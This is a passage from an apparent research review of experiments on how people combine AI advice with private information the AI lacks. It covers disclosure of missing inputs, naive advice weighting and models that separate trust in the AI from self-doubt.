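| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations and hints | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between one pilot and six is statistically significant (p = .02 in a one-sided test for an increase), but the estimate is very imprecise. The error was six times as common with recommendations (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 39). The increases with the other two versions were not significant.

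The groups differ less in how many pilots thought of traffic than in how many avoided Hanover. Of the seven pilots who avoided Hanover with information only, two did so for reasons other than traffic, such as Berlin being closer. So five of the eight pilots without recommendations thought of traffic, compared with two of the eight with recommendations. The same statistical test on these numbers gives p = .16. The software may therefore have affected the choice of Hanover partly by making Hanover attractive, and only partly by making pilots forget about traffic. For example, it marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, which several pilots found hard to ignore although they considered the runway safe.

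Still, both pilots who had recommendations and thought of traffic first considered airports of their own choice, without looking at the recommended ones. This fits the idea that people are more likely to remember what the AI leaves out if they think about the case before they see the advice. In the house-price and hiring experiments, all participants had to do this, because they gave an answer before seeing the advice.

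The experiment had no version in which the software received the traffic information, so it compared advice that didn't account for the traffic with no advice. It can't show how pilots would have used the same recommendations from software that had this information. The scenario also came last, after two in which the software had performed reasonably well, which may have made pilots less watchful.

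Information can also be spread across a group. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) asked 81 teams of students to choose the best of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. There were 40 facts, ten about each candidate. Every team member knew the same 16, and each also knew eight that no teammate did. The shared facts made the best candidate look like one of the worst, so a team could usually find the right answer only by pooling what its members knew. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile.

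Some teams could consult a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, a now outdated language model. In one condition, the chatbot had all 40 facts and recommended the best candidate. In another, it had only the 24 facts that one team member had, and it recommended one of the wrong candidates. The researchers did not tell teams how many of the facts the chatbot had.

| | No AI | AI with all the facts | AI with some of the facts |
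|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Teams that accepted the AI's advice | – | 79% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.47 | 3.21 |

Teams accepted the partly informed AI's advice half as often as the other AI's, trusted it less, and questioned its answers more. They may have noticed that it was missing information. But its advice was always wrong and the other AI's was always right, so they could also have rejected it just because it conflicted with facts they knew. Rejecting it did not help them much, since roughly half of the teams that did so chose another wrong candidate.

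The condition also hid information from the people. Teams with the partly informed AI had two members instead of three, with the AI replacing the third. The two members together had 32 facts, and only the AI had the other eight. To find the best candidate, they had to reject the AI's recommendation but use the facts behind it. Teams discussed the AI's unique facts a great deal, but getting all of its information was not associated with better decisions. In all eight teams that chose correctly, at least one member had preferred the best candidate before the discussion began.

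Zercher and colleagues attribute the lower trust to social validation, the tendency to give more weight to information that someone else can confirm. At least one team member could confirm each fact from the fully informed AI, while nobody could confirm the eight facts that only the partly informed AI knew. The University of Mannheim's summary for a general audience, *AI as a Team Member* (2026), goes further and states that people trust information from an AI only if they can check it against their own knowledge. The experiment can't establish this, because the AI whose facts people could check also gave good advice. A fairer test would compare AIs that gave equally accurate advice but drew on facts that were easier or harder to confirm.

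### What could reconcile the results

The experiments with the clearest results changed different things. Zhang and colleagues took a fact away from the AI without changing what people knew, whereas Hemmer and colleagues and Chen and colleagues gave people an extra fact without changing the AI. An extra fact improves people's first answers, so their final answers tend to improve even if they use the advice exactly as before. People may therefore make good use of private information yet hardly adjust for what the AI lacks. The results also fit the possibility that people adjust whenever it matters, because adjusting hardly mattered in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

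The hidden facts differed greatly in value. Personality had the largest weight in the hiring formula, and no other rating could replace it. Marital status was easier to replace in the income model, probably because age, sex and working hours provide much of the same information about income.

Private information is also useful only if it helps people on cases that the AI gets wrong. A second experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, in which they hid nothing, shows the effect of an AI making different mistakes from people. They had 144 people classify 15 distorted pictures with one of two AIs. Both AIs were wrong on 4 of the 15, but one had been trained to do well on pictures that people find difficult. Working alone, people were wrong about 30% of the time. Their final answers were wrong 25% of the time with the ordinary AI and 15% of the time with the other. The available gain was 6 points with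 the ordinary AI, of which people achieved 58%, and 25 points with the other, of which they achieved 89%.

The photograph probably helped people in a similar way, with houses whose appearance made the AI's prediction too high or too low. In the income study, people and the AI struggled with the same cases, so people who knew when to doubt the AI still would not have known the right answer. This may be why participants there did no better than the AI alone, even when they could see from its confidence score which predictions were doubtful.

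The difference between facts on the screen and facts people have to think of is another plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The airline pilots and student teams faced far more complicated tasks than the online participants, and the researchers did not compare a visible fact with one people had to recall. A masking study could do this by showing the income figure to some participants and letting others click a button to see it. If the second group rarely clicks after the AI has given its advice, the difficulty is in remembering to look rather than in using what they find.

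Testing whether people adjust for what the AI lacks would require repeating the comparison by Zhang and colleagues with a mask that lowers the AI's accuracy more. The house-price model used by Holstein and colleagues lost almost 11 points of accuracy without three of its features. If the income model had lost 10 points on the cases participants saw, it would have been right in 50% of disagreements instead of 62%, again assuming independent errors. Participants who understood what the AI lacked would then have had good reason to switch less often, and a study with a few hundred participants could show whether they did.

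## Telling people what the AI cannot see

People may fail to discount advice from an AI that lacks a fact because they don't know the AI lacks it, have forgotten, or don't know how much the fact matters. Researchers can address some of these problems by telling participants what is missing. They have tried several ways of doing this, and some changed how people used the advice without improving their decisions.

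### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose participants can see a loan applicant's income but the AI can't. The researcher can choose how much to tell participants about this difference, and each choice lets the study answer a different question.

| Level | What the participant reads | Question the study can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No information about the AI's inputs | Do people work out for themselves that the AI lacks a fact? |
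| General warning | "The AI may not have all the information you have." | Do people become more cautious about the AI in general? |
| List of inputs | "The AI uses the loan size, job and credit history." | Can people find the gap and allow for it? |
| Marker in each case | "Not available to the AI" beside the income figure | Do people allow for a gap that is always in view? |
| Prompt to think | The marker, plus "Consider how this might change the prediction." | Do people allow for the gap when the screen asks them to? |

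Telling participants nothing about what the AI cannot see resembles how people use some real systems. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* cites interviews in which staff at a child-maltreatment hotline were unsure what information their risk model had. But participants who are told nothing and follow the AI too often haven't necessarily reasoned badly. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, they lacked the information they needed to do better.

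A general warning doesn't help people tell good advice from bad. A participant who reads it can only overrule the AI more often across all loans, including those where the income is typical and the advice is fine. None of the experiments below tested such a warning on its own.

Participants can use a list of the AI's inputs to work out what it cannot see, but they have to compare the list with their own information and remember the difference. Even knowing what the AI lacks may not stop them from being swayed by it. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants knew that the AI lacked the personality rating, but reading its reasoning still made them agree with it more.

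Markers and prompts remove the need to remember what the AI cannot see, but they also suggest that the missing fact is important. Some participants may overrule the AI because they think the researcher wants them to. A researcher can check for this by also hiding a useless fact from the AI, such as the applicant's account number, and marking it the same way. If participants deviate from the advice as much for the account number as for the income, they are responding to the marker.

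Researchers can also easily confuse the effect of telling participants about a missing input with the effect of the missing input itself. If they hide income from the AI and tell participants so, the advice gets worse and participants also learn that the AI lacks this information. Researchers can separate the two effects with four groups, varying whether the AI has the income figure and whether participants know which inputs it uses. Comparing the informed and uninformed groups whose AI lacks the figure shows the effect of disclosure, because both groups get the same advice.

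A notice at the start can change participants' first answers too, by drawing their attention to income. Showing it only after the first answer avoids this on the first loan, but participants will remember it on later loans. The researcher should therefore check whether the two groups' first answers begin to differ.

### Giving the AI the same weight every time

People who know that they have private information still have to decide when to use it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, proposed that people tend towards naive advice weighting:

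final forecast = *w* × own forecast + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's forecast

Here *w* is the weight on the person's own forecast, and it is the same in every case, even when the person has useful information that the algorithm lacks.

For example, a shop manager has to forecast sales of four products. The algorithm uses past sales and predicts 100 for each. The manager also knows that a local festival will raise demand for products C and D, and expects it to add 40 sales to each, though it will really add 50. But the manager is worse than the algorithm at reading past sales, and these errors add 20 to the manager's forecasts for A and C and subtract 20 from those for B and D.

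| Product | Festival | Algorithm | Manager alone | Halfway between | Algorithm plus 40 for the festival | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| B | No | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| C | Yes | 100 | 160 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| D | Yes | 100 | 120 | 110 | 140 | 150 |
| Average error | | 25 | 20 | 20 | 5 | |

A manager who always settles halfway does no better than one who ignores the algorithm. For A and B, the manager has nothing to add and should accept the algorithm's forecast, so halfway is too far from it. For C and D, halfway is too close to a forecast that leaves out the festival. Choosing a better fixed weight doesn't help much. The best one, five-sixths on the manager's own forecast, still leaves an average error of 16.7.

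If the manager instead accepted the algorithm's forecasts for A and B and kept their own for C and D, the average error would be 10. On average, this manager also gives the algorithm half the weight. A study that reported only average reliance would find no difference between the two managers, although one's average error is twice the other's. To detect naive advice weighting, the researcher has to compare how far people deviate from the advice in cases where the private information matters and cases where it doesn't. In a yes/no task such as the loan decision, the equivalent of naive advice weighting is to switch equally often whether or not the applicant's income is surprising for their job.

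Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants leaned towards naive advice weighting, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

In another experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%, because people became better at judging when and how to deviate from the algorithm. Feature transparency corresponds to the list of inputs in the table of disclosure levels. For example, a manager who learns that the algorithm uses only past sales can see that she should adjust its forecast for the festival but not for a hunch about past sales.

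Another experiment tried to stop people from averaging at all by encouraging them to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it using only their private information, as in the "plus 40" column above. Error fell by 34%. This figure and the 25% come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the extra step adds.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, a 2021 paper, gives a theoretical reason why this works. It compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking them only how much their private information should change the algorithm's forecast. The two methods are equally accurate if people read the shared data with perfect consistency. In the example, a manager working alone who read past sales correctly would forecast 100, 100, 140 and 140, the same as in the "plus 40" column. The advantage of asking only for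 the adjustment grows as people make more random error with the shared data, and shrinks as they make more random error with their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

If the researcher in a masking study asks only for an adjustment, participants never give a complete answer of their own, so the researcher can't measure their unaided accuracy or how far the advice moved them. The method also assumes that the algorithm's forecast doesn't already reflect any of the private information. If the festival takes place every year, last year's sales already reflect it, and a manager who adds 40 will count part of its effect twice. This is a form of the correlation neglect that Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists.

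### Naming the missing facts

Holstein and colleagues compared a single notice with constant reminders. In their house-price study, 664 participants saw eight features of each house, but the model lacked three of them: the materials rating, bathrooms and heating. One group was not told this. A second group read a notice at the start of the practice phase listing the missing features. The third group read the same notice and then saw the three features highlighted in yellow for every house, with a message suggesting that they might want to consider that the model lacked them.

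Participants saw the model's price from the start, so the experiment has no switch rate. Holstein and colleagues instead used a regression to measure how well the model's price and the three missing features together explained participants' predictions. With constant reminders, the unexplained variation fell to almost half. All of this drop came from the participants, about a quarter of the total, who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale.

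One of these experienced participants, who had read only the initial notice, commented that they ignored the model because its predictions "were missing information". Another, who saw constant reminders, said they assumed that the model's price was right for a house with average materials and one or two bathrooms, and then raised or lowered it. This is the same strategy as adding 40 for the festival. But the regression shows no measurable change in the weight that experienced participants gave the model's price, so the reminders may have made their predictions more consistent without leading them to rely more on the model.

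Participants in every group predicted prices more accurately than the model did:

| Notice about the missing features | Participants' average improvement on the model |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| At the start only | $15,560 |
| At the start and for every house | $20,226 |

Neither kind of notice significantly changed participants' overall accuracy compared with giving no notice, but the single notice significantly increased errors among less experienced people. The evidence for this increase is thin, since the effect was small, at 0.035 standard deviations, and just under twice its standard error. The regression also allowed for differences between houses but not between people, so it treated 12 predictions from one person as if they came from 12 people. This usually makes results look more certain than they are.

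Holstein and colleagues suggest that the single notice may have discouraged less experienced people from using the model without showing them how to use it better. Their regression provides little support for this, since these participants did not give the model's price measurably less weight. They did predict higher prices overall, perhaps because they assumed that the missing features would add to a house's value. On half of the houses, those features should have lowered the model's price.

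Naming what is missing can also lead people to adjust for information that barely matters. The heating feature would have added almost nothing to the model, but less experienced participants who had read a notice tried to use it during practice. They stopped by the test phase, presumably because of the feedback. In a study without feedback, they might have continued.

The reminders may also have had little room to help, because even participants who read no notice learned to use the two useful features. Holstein and colleagues expect reminders to help more where people face hundreds of features instead of eight, as hotline staff do, or rarely find out whether they were right. A fairer test of disclosure would therefore use more features and not tell participants whether they were right.

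### Highlighting what the AI adds

Disclosure can also tell people what information the AI has that they lack. In the house-pricing experiment by Guo and colleagues, 421 participants revised their guesses after seeing a prediction from one of two AIs. One AI used all six features, including two that participants couldn't interpret, and the second used only the other four.

Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw each feature's effect on it in dollars, calculated with SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. A final group saw these dollar amounts with certain features highlighted.

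Guo and colleagues chose the highlights using unaided guesses they had collected from other people. They estimated how much the AI's prediction could improve on such guesses for a given house, and divided that improvement among the features. A feature that strongly affected the AI's price would therefore not be highlighted if people's own guesses already reflected it. On-screen text described the highlights as marking where the model got information that complemented people's own.

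The table shows how far each group's average percentage error fell after they saw the AI's output, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI with all six features | AI with the four readable features |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Prediction and dollar amounts | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Prediction, dollar amounts and highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

When the AI had information that people lacked, the highlights improved their revised prices by about one point more than the prediction alone did, while the dollar amounts by themselves made no difference. When the AI had little to add, participants who saw highlights did about one point worse than those who saw only the prediction. The highlights could then fall only on features that participants had already considered, so people may have counted the same evidence twice.

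The reported significance tests treat all 840 answers from a group of 70 people as independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest (0.010 for the highlights against the prediction alone). Still, the gain doesn't seem to come from participants generally moving their prices closer to the AI's. With the six-feature AI, the middle half of the differences between final prices and the AI's ranged from about 3% to 25% of the sale price, both with highlights and with the prediction alone.

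Guo and colleagues did not test highlighting facts that the person has and the AI lacks. Their method could produce such highlights if the researcher swapped the roles of the person and the AI and estimated how much each fact would add to the AI's predictions. In the house-price study by Holstein and colleagues, this would probably have highlighted the materials rating but not the heating.

### Better decisions or just more agreement

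An AI may also draw on several kinds of evidence that conflict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions if they can see what each kind of evidence suggests. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria saw photographs of used cars and a list of each car's attributes, such as mileage and age, and judged whether the asking prices were reasonable or too high.

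The researchers queried GPT-5.1, a language model, three times about each car, once with the photographs, once with the attributes, and once with both. Every query included the asking price. All participants saw the advice based on both the photographs and the attributes. Half of them also saw the separate advice based on each. Half of each group also read short explanations.

| Advice shown | Correct decisions | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice |
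|---|---|---|---|
| Combined only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| Combined and separate | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Combined, with explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| Combined and separate, with explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

Separate advice made people agree with the combined advice more often, whether the combined advice was right or wrong. Its effect on the share of correct decisions, 2.2 points on average, was not statistically significant. Explanations raised that share by 2.9 points, which was significant in the planned one-sided test, but they did not detectably improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Participants did not give an answer before seeing the advice, so agreeing with it does not necessarily mean they relied on it.

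Showing the separate opinions made almost no difference when they conflicted. For cars where they matched, showing them raised agreement with correct advice from 71% to 80%, but reduced the share of wrong advice that people overruled from 38% to 25%. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether the opinions matched or not. Participants had no way of knowing this, and received no feedback that could have helped them learn it. Outside the experiment, conflicting evidence often does go with less reliable predictions, so there is some reason to find agreement reassuring, although two answers from the same model can easily share the same mistake.

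The top and bottom rows of the table show how accuracy can rise without better judgment. Between them, participants agreed with correct advice 9.6 points more often and overruled wrong advice 8.4 points less often. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the cars, accuracy rose by 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points. A participant who always followed the AI would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

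The same change in behaviour could do harm in a masking study, because a display that makes advice more persuasive is most dangerous when the person knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose the AI can't see applicants' incomes, and its advice is right only 30% of the time on loans where the income is surprisingly low. The change would then lower accuracy on those loans by 3 points.

The methods that most clearly improved decisions were telling people which features the algorithm uses and getting them to adjust its forecast only for their private information. Highlights helped when the AI had something to add but seem to have done harm when it didn't. Holstein and colleagues' reminders changed how people combined the information but did not detectably improve accuracy, and separate advice mainly increased agreement. The successful methods helped people work out what they and the AI could each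 contribute, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this is why those methods worked.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advisers, describes a test of three interventions designed to reduce reliance on language models. Each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some participants also became more confident after relying on the AI poorly. The review describes another experiment in which people followed wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves. Those contradictions appeared in wrong answers, whereas the conflicts in the used-car experiment did not indicate whether the advice was right.

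A researcher testing a notice about missing income should therefore report its effect separately for loans where the income figure should change the decision and loans where it shouldn't. If participants overrule the AI more often on both, the notice has only made them more sceptical. A useful notice would make them overrule it more often only on the loans where income matters.

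## Separating trust in the AI from doubt about oneself

If hiding the borrower's income raises the switch rate, the researcher still has to find out why. There are at least five possible causes, and several can operate at once:

- Weaker evidence: participants know less about the loan and sensibly let the AI's advice count for more.
- Excessive self-doubt: participants who are still right 60% of the time feel that they are only guessing.
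- A changed belief about the AI: participants think better of its advice than before, perhaps because they assume it can see the income.
- Guesses about the gap: participants suppose that the borrower concealed a low income, so they accept the advice "default" more readily and "repay" less readily.
- Less effort: with part of the case missing, working out an answer seems pointless, and participants copy the AI's.

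Trust is an attitude towards the AI, so only the changed belief about the AI is a change in trust. The other four can raise the switch rate without changing what participants think of the AI. Falls in reliance are just as ambiguous. When people in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment could see the personality rating, they agreed with the AI less often, but they also had better evidence of their own. An unchanged switch rate, like the one in the 2020 income study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, can also result from two changes that cancel out.

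Research from before 2025 suggests that people's reliance on advice depends a good deal on how well they think they can do the task themselves. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) summarises several experiments on task difficulty. In one, people relied more on a decision aid when a task felt hard, and this feeling mattered more than the task's objective complexity. In another, people relied more on an AI for cases unlike those it had trained on, because they thought they were doing badly on these cases themselves. AIs often do worse on such cases too, so self-doubt can make people rely more on advice that is less accurate.

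### A model with two weights

A simple model shows why the switch rate alone can't identify the cause. Let *m* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's unaided accuracy. When the two disagree,

log-odds of choosing the AI's answer = *b* × log[*m*/(1 − *m*)] − *a* × log[*h*/(1 − *h*)]

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An accuracy of 75% means odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of 1.10, an accuracy of 60% means log-odds of 0.41, and a coin toss has log-odds of zero. The first logarithm measures the strength of the AI's evidence, and the second measures the strength of the person's own evidence. *b* and *a*, respectively, show how much weight the person gives to each.

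If both weights are 1, the model gives the same result as Bayes' rule. In the 80/60/75 example, the participant would switch in 43% of disagreements when income is visible and 67% when it is hidden. The switch rate rises by 24 points because hiding income weakens the participant's own evidence, even though neither weight has changed.

Agarwal and colleagues applied a model of this form to the probabilities that radiologists reported. They call it automation bias when people give the AI's evidence more weight than their own, and automation neglect when they give it less. They leave open whether people who use the wrong weights reason badly or reason well from a mistaken idea of the AI.

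Now suppose that participants with income hidden switch in 75% of disagreements instead of 67%. They might be ignoring their own evidence or overweighting the AI's:

| Participant | *a* | *b* | AI right 60% | AI right 75% | AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both correctly | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| Ignores own evidence | 0 | 1 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Overweights the AI | 1 | 1.37 | 54% | 75% | 93% |

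The last three columns show the switch rate for AIs of different accuracy. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the last two participants switch equally often. Any pair of weights with *b* = 1 + 0.37*a* gives the same switch rate of 75%.

The weights can also represent mistaken beliefs. A participant with *a* = 0 acts as if their own answers were coin tosses. One with *b* = 1.37 acts as if an AI that is right 75% of the time were right 82% of the time. If hiding the income makes a participant less accurate but they still believe they are right 80% of the time, their *a* is about 3.4. Their switch rate stays at 43%, so hiding the income seems to have no effect, although it has made them badly overconfident.

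### What the model assumes

The model assumes that people choose the AI's answer as often as they think it is right. Someone who is 75% sure that the AI is right when they disagree would switch to its answer 75% of the time. A person who always chooses the answer they think is more likely would switch every time, whether they ignored their own evidence or overweighted the AI's, so researchers could not infer the weights from the switch rate. The model also assumes that errors are independent, all cases are equally hard, and the weights do not change with the AI's accuracy.

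It also assumes that one pair of weights describes everyone. *Mix and Match* argues against this kind of average and models people as a mixture of types who use AI advice in different ways. If three-quarters of participants always switch and a quarter never do, the switch rate would be 75%, but *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 would describe nobody. Advice may also change how people read the case itself. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) models AI assistance as changing the weight people give to different pieces of information. Asking for a first answer before showing the advice guards against this on the current case but not on later ones.

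Kovach and colleagues fitted a version of the two-weight model to their experiment on guessing ages from photographs. Participants' first estimates pointed to the right answer 62% of the time and the AI's advice did so 76% of the time, close to the accuracies in the example. The best fit gave a weight of 0.51 to the AI's evidence and 0.78 to participants' own, with a slight lean towards answering "over 21". By this measure, people gave too little weight to both sources, especially the AI.

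But two other rules predicted people's estimates better. Under one, people don't change an estimate that already agrees with the AI, and otherwise move it 56% of the way to 50%. This rule allows for the 79% of estimates that participants left unchanged, which the two-weight model can't explain. But it also implies that nobody would ever change their answer, because someone who starts below 50% also ends below 50%. A more flexible version, in which each person has their own threshold for agreeing with the AI, avoids this problem. So researchers can use the two weights to summarise behaviour, but shouldn't treat them as a description of how people think.

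### Varying the AI's accuracy

Based on the table, varying the AI's accuracy could separate the two participants, because the one who overweights the AI responds more strongly to the change. If the AI is right 60% of the time, this participant switches in 54% of disagreements, and the one who ignores their own evidence switches in 60%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the rates are 93% and 90%.

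A researcher can therefore show participants masked cases with advice from AIs of two known accuracies, and calculate *b* by dividing the change in the log-odds of switching by the change in the AI's log-odds. For the participant who overweights the AI, the log-odds of switching rise from 0.15 to 2.60 while the AI's rise from 0.41 to 2.20, so *b* is 1.37. The researcher can work out *a* from the switch rate and the participant's unaided accuracy. Repeating this with the income visible shows which weight the mask changed.

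The differences are small, so detecting them takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of telling a *b* of 1.37 from a *b* of 1, the researcher needs about 350 disagreements at each of the two accuracies, which requires nearly 1,600 cases in all. Because answers from the same person tend to be alike, the researcher needs even more cases than that.

The method also works only if extra trust multiplies the AI's evidence. Participants might instead add a fixed 0.41 to the log-odds in favor of any AI's advice, however accurate the AI is. With income hidden, this bonus would exactly cancel their own evidence, so their switch rates would be 60%, 75% and 90%, the same as for someone who ignores their own evidence.

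To separate trust in the AI from doubt about oneself, the researcher must also vary the person's evidence, for example by using a milder mask that lets people answer correctly 70% of the time. If the AI is right 75% of the time, someone who ignores their own evidence will still switch in 75% of disagreements, while someone who gives the AI's advice a fixed amount of extra weight will switch in 66%.

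Participants also have to believe the accuracy they read. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Afterwards, they estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 67% among those told nothing. If people shrink every stated accuracy towards 50% in this way, the estimate of *b* will be too low even if they give full weight to what they believe. Practice cases with feedback may work better than a stated figure, and the researcher can check what participants believe by asking them how accurate each AI was.

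### Asking about both accuracies

A more direct approach is to ask participants how many of 20 similar loans they would judge correctly on their own, and how many the AI would. If hiding information lowers the first estimate but not the second, participants have become less sure of themselves without thinking better of the AI. Comparing the first estimate with their actual accuracy without the AI shows whether they doubt themselves too much.

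Kovach and colleagues asked participants to rate the AI's accuracy as a percentage, but their confidence in themselves on a scale from "not confident" to "extremely confident". These answers can't be compared, because a confidence of 75 doesn't mean that people expect to be right 75% of the time. The 32 participants who never changed an estimate reported more confidence in themselves than the others (79 against 74) and rated the AI as less accurate (62% against 68%). Both differences were in the expected direction, but with so few people neither was significant.

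Asking the same question repeatedly can also create problems. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues planned to ask participants how difficult each decision was, but dropped the question after testing it. Participants' use of the scale drifted as they saw easier or harder cases, and the question distracted them from the task. Asking once per block of cases would interrupt participants less.

People's stated opinion of an AI may also differ from the weight they give its advice. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, but on average the radiologists gave its evidence about a quarter of the proper weight.

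Researchers can also try to change people's self-confidence and see whether their reliance on the AI changes too. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that people with inappropriate self-confidence also tended to rely on AI inappropriately. It tested three ways of correcting their confidence: asking them to consider the opposite answer, asking them to think of their answer as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

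*Who Should I Trust* (2023) built an approximate model of how each person makes decisions, used it to estimate how likely the person was to be right on a given case, and compared that with the AI's chance of being right. In an experiment with 293 participants, three ways of using these estimates led people to rely on the AI more appropriately, especially when the AI was wrong.

If such a correction removes the extra switching that a mask causes, self-doubt is a plausible explanation. But the correction can also affect other causes of switching. Considering the opposite answer may make people work harder on the case, and feedback on their accuracy can help them decide when to switch.

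### Matching accuracy and delegating cases

Another approach is to make participants equally accurate in both conditions. For example, a researcher could select easier loans for the masked condition, so that people are right 70% of the time in both. If they still switch to the AI's answer more often when the income is hidden, a loss of accuracy can't be the reason. The remaining explanations are self-doubt, a changed view of the AI, guesses about the missing income, and less effort.

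Zhang, Buchner and colleagues offer a way to match difficulty without asking participants about it. They gave short biographies to people who had no AI advice, had them choose one of five professions for each, and recorded the share who picked the most popular answer. The difficulty score is

1 − (share − 0.2) / 0.8

The measure is 0 if everyone picks the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. For a yes/no question, both 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.5. A case counts as easy if everyone makes the same mistake on it, so the researcher should match accuracy as well.

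Conditions with the same average accuracy may still differ. In the earlier example, participants were right on 60% of the masked files, but their best switch rate was 100% if all the files were equally hard and 83% if a quarter of them were clear. The researcher should therefore also match how accuracy varies between cases. Easier loans may also be easier for the AI, so its accuracy should be matched in the same way. Tsuchiya and Baba matched average accuracy exactly by selecting only AIs that were right on 35 of 50 test cases. Participants' reliance still changed with how many of the AIs agreed on a case, so equal average accuracy doesn't guarantee that people will trust the advice equally in every case.

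The researcher can also have participants decide whether to hand the case to the AI before they see its answer, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy did in some of their conditions. Their decision then can't depend on whether the answer looks plausible. But participants still have to compare themselves with the AI, so they may delegate because they rate the AI highly or because they rate themselves poorly.

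Replacing the AI with a lottery solves this problem. The researcher offers participants a choice between being paid if their own answer is right and being paid with a stated probability, such as 65%. The researcher varies the probability to find where participants are indifferent between the two options, which shows how likely they think they are to be right. A similar choice between the AI's unseen answer and a lottery shows how likely they think the AI is to be right. The method takes time, and people may dislike gambling or leaving decisions to a machine, so it works best for comparing the same people with and without the mask.

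Two of the other causes show up in ordinary data. If participants think a missing income means a low one, they will switch more often when the AI advises "default" than when it advises "repay". If they are making less effort, their first answers will be faster and less accurate than those of people who are paid more for a correct first answer on the same masked cases.

### Models that estimate hidden strategies

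Many AI tools show their advice with the case, so the user never gives a first answer. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that estimates how often such users switch to the AI's answer. The model was tested on the noisy-picture task described earlier, again with three AIs of different accuracy. Sixty people saw the advice with the picture on some trials and worked alone on others. Another 75 people gave a first answer on every trial before seeing the advice.

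The model starts with the trials without advice. It estimates each person's ability and each picture's difficulty, and from these the probability θ that a given person would be right on a given picture alone. It then assumes that people keep an answer that the AI shares, and otherwise switch with probability *s*. When the AI is right,

P(final answer right) = θ + (1 − θ) × *s*

For example, if people are right 50% of the time alone and 80% of the time with correct advice, *s* is 0.6. The model estimates *s* separately for each AI, for three levels of the person's confidence and for four levels of the AI's confidence.

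The estimated patterns were similar to those in the group that gave first answers, although the exact rates differed. People switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall. Accuracy with advice was also similar. With the three AIs, it was 57%, 62% and 68% when advice came with the picture, and 56%, 61% and 65% when it came after a first answer.

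Tejeda and colleagues also compared people's strategies with randomly generated ones. The average participant's strategy beat 97% of the random ones with the weakest AI, 87% with the middle one and 92% with the best. But random strategies are easy to beat, because many of them follow the AI least when it is most confident.

This approach is especially useful for a masking study because it estimates switching at each level of confidence. Suppose people switch in 80% of disagreements when they are unsure and 30% when they are sure, whether or not the researcher has hidden something. If a mask raises the share of disagreements in which they are unsure from 20% to 60%, the overall switch rate rises from 40% to 60%. The increase comes entirely from people being unsure more often, so the researcher need not assume that they trust the AI more. If people instead switched more often at every level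 of confidence, greater trust in the AI would be a more likely explanation.

The model assumes that a person who is wrong is equally likely to choose any of the 15 wrong categories. But noise may make both a person and an AI mistake the same cat for a dog. The model would count most of these shared mistakes as cases where the person followed the AI, and so overestimate the switch rate. Hiding the same information from both is likely to increase this overestimate. The method also needs many unaided answers under each mask. In the experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, a typical picture had 15 answers without advice and 45 with it.

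An easier alternative is to choose cases on which people and the AI usually disagree. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues had 12 volunteers judge 30 biographies that their AI had misclassified. They dropped the 11 on which the volunteers' most common answer matched the AI's, then used 14 of the other 19 to measure overreliance. Some participants will still reach the AI's answer on their own, so the measure works for comparing groups but not for judging one person's decision.

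Other models start with an assumption about why people rely on AI. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* argues that these decisions often stem from feelings such as trust, whereas earlier models assumed that people weigh costs and benefits. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), the decision depends on self-confidence, which varies with the task and the person's traits. Both ideas are reasonable, but a researcher who fits only one of these models to switch rates will attribute any change to the factor in that model. Separating trust from self-doubt requires a model with both factors and data that include something that affects only one of them.

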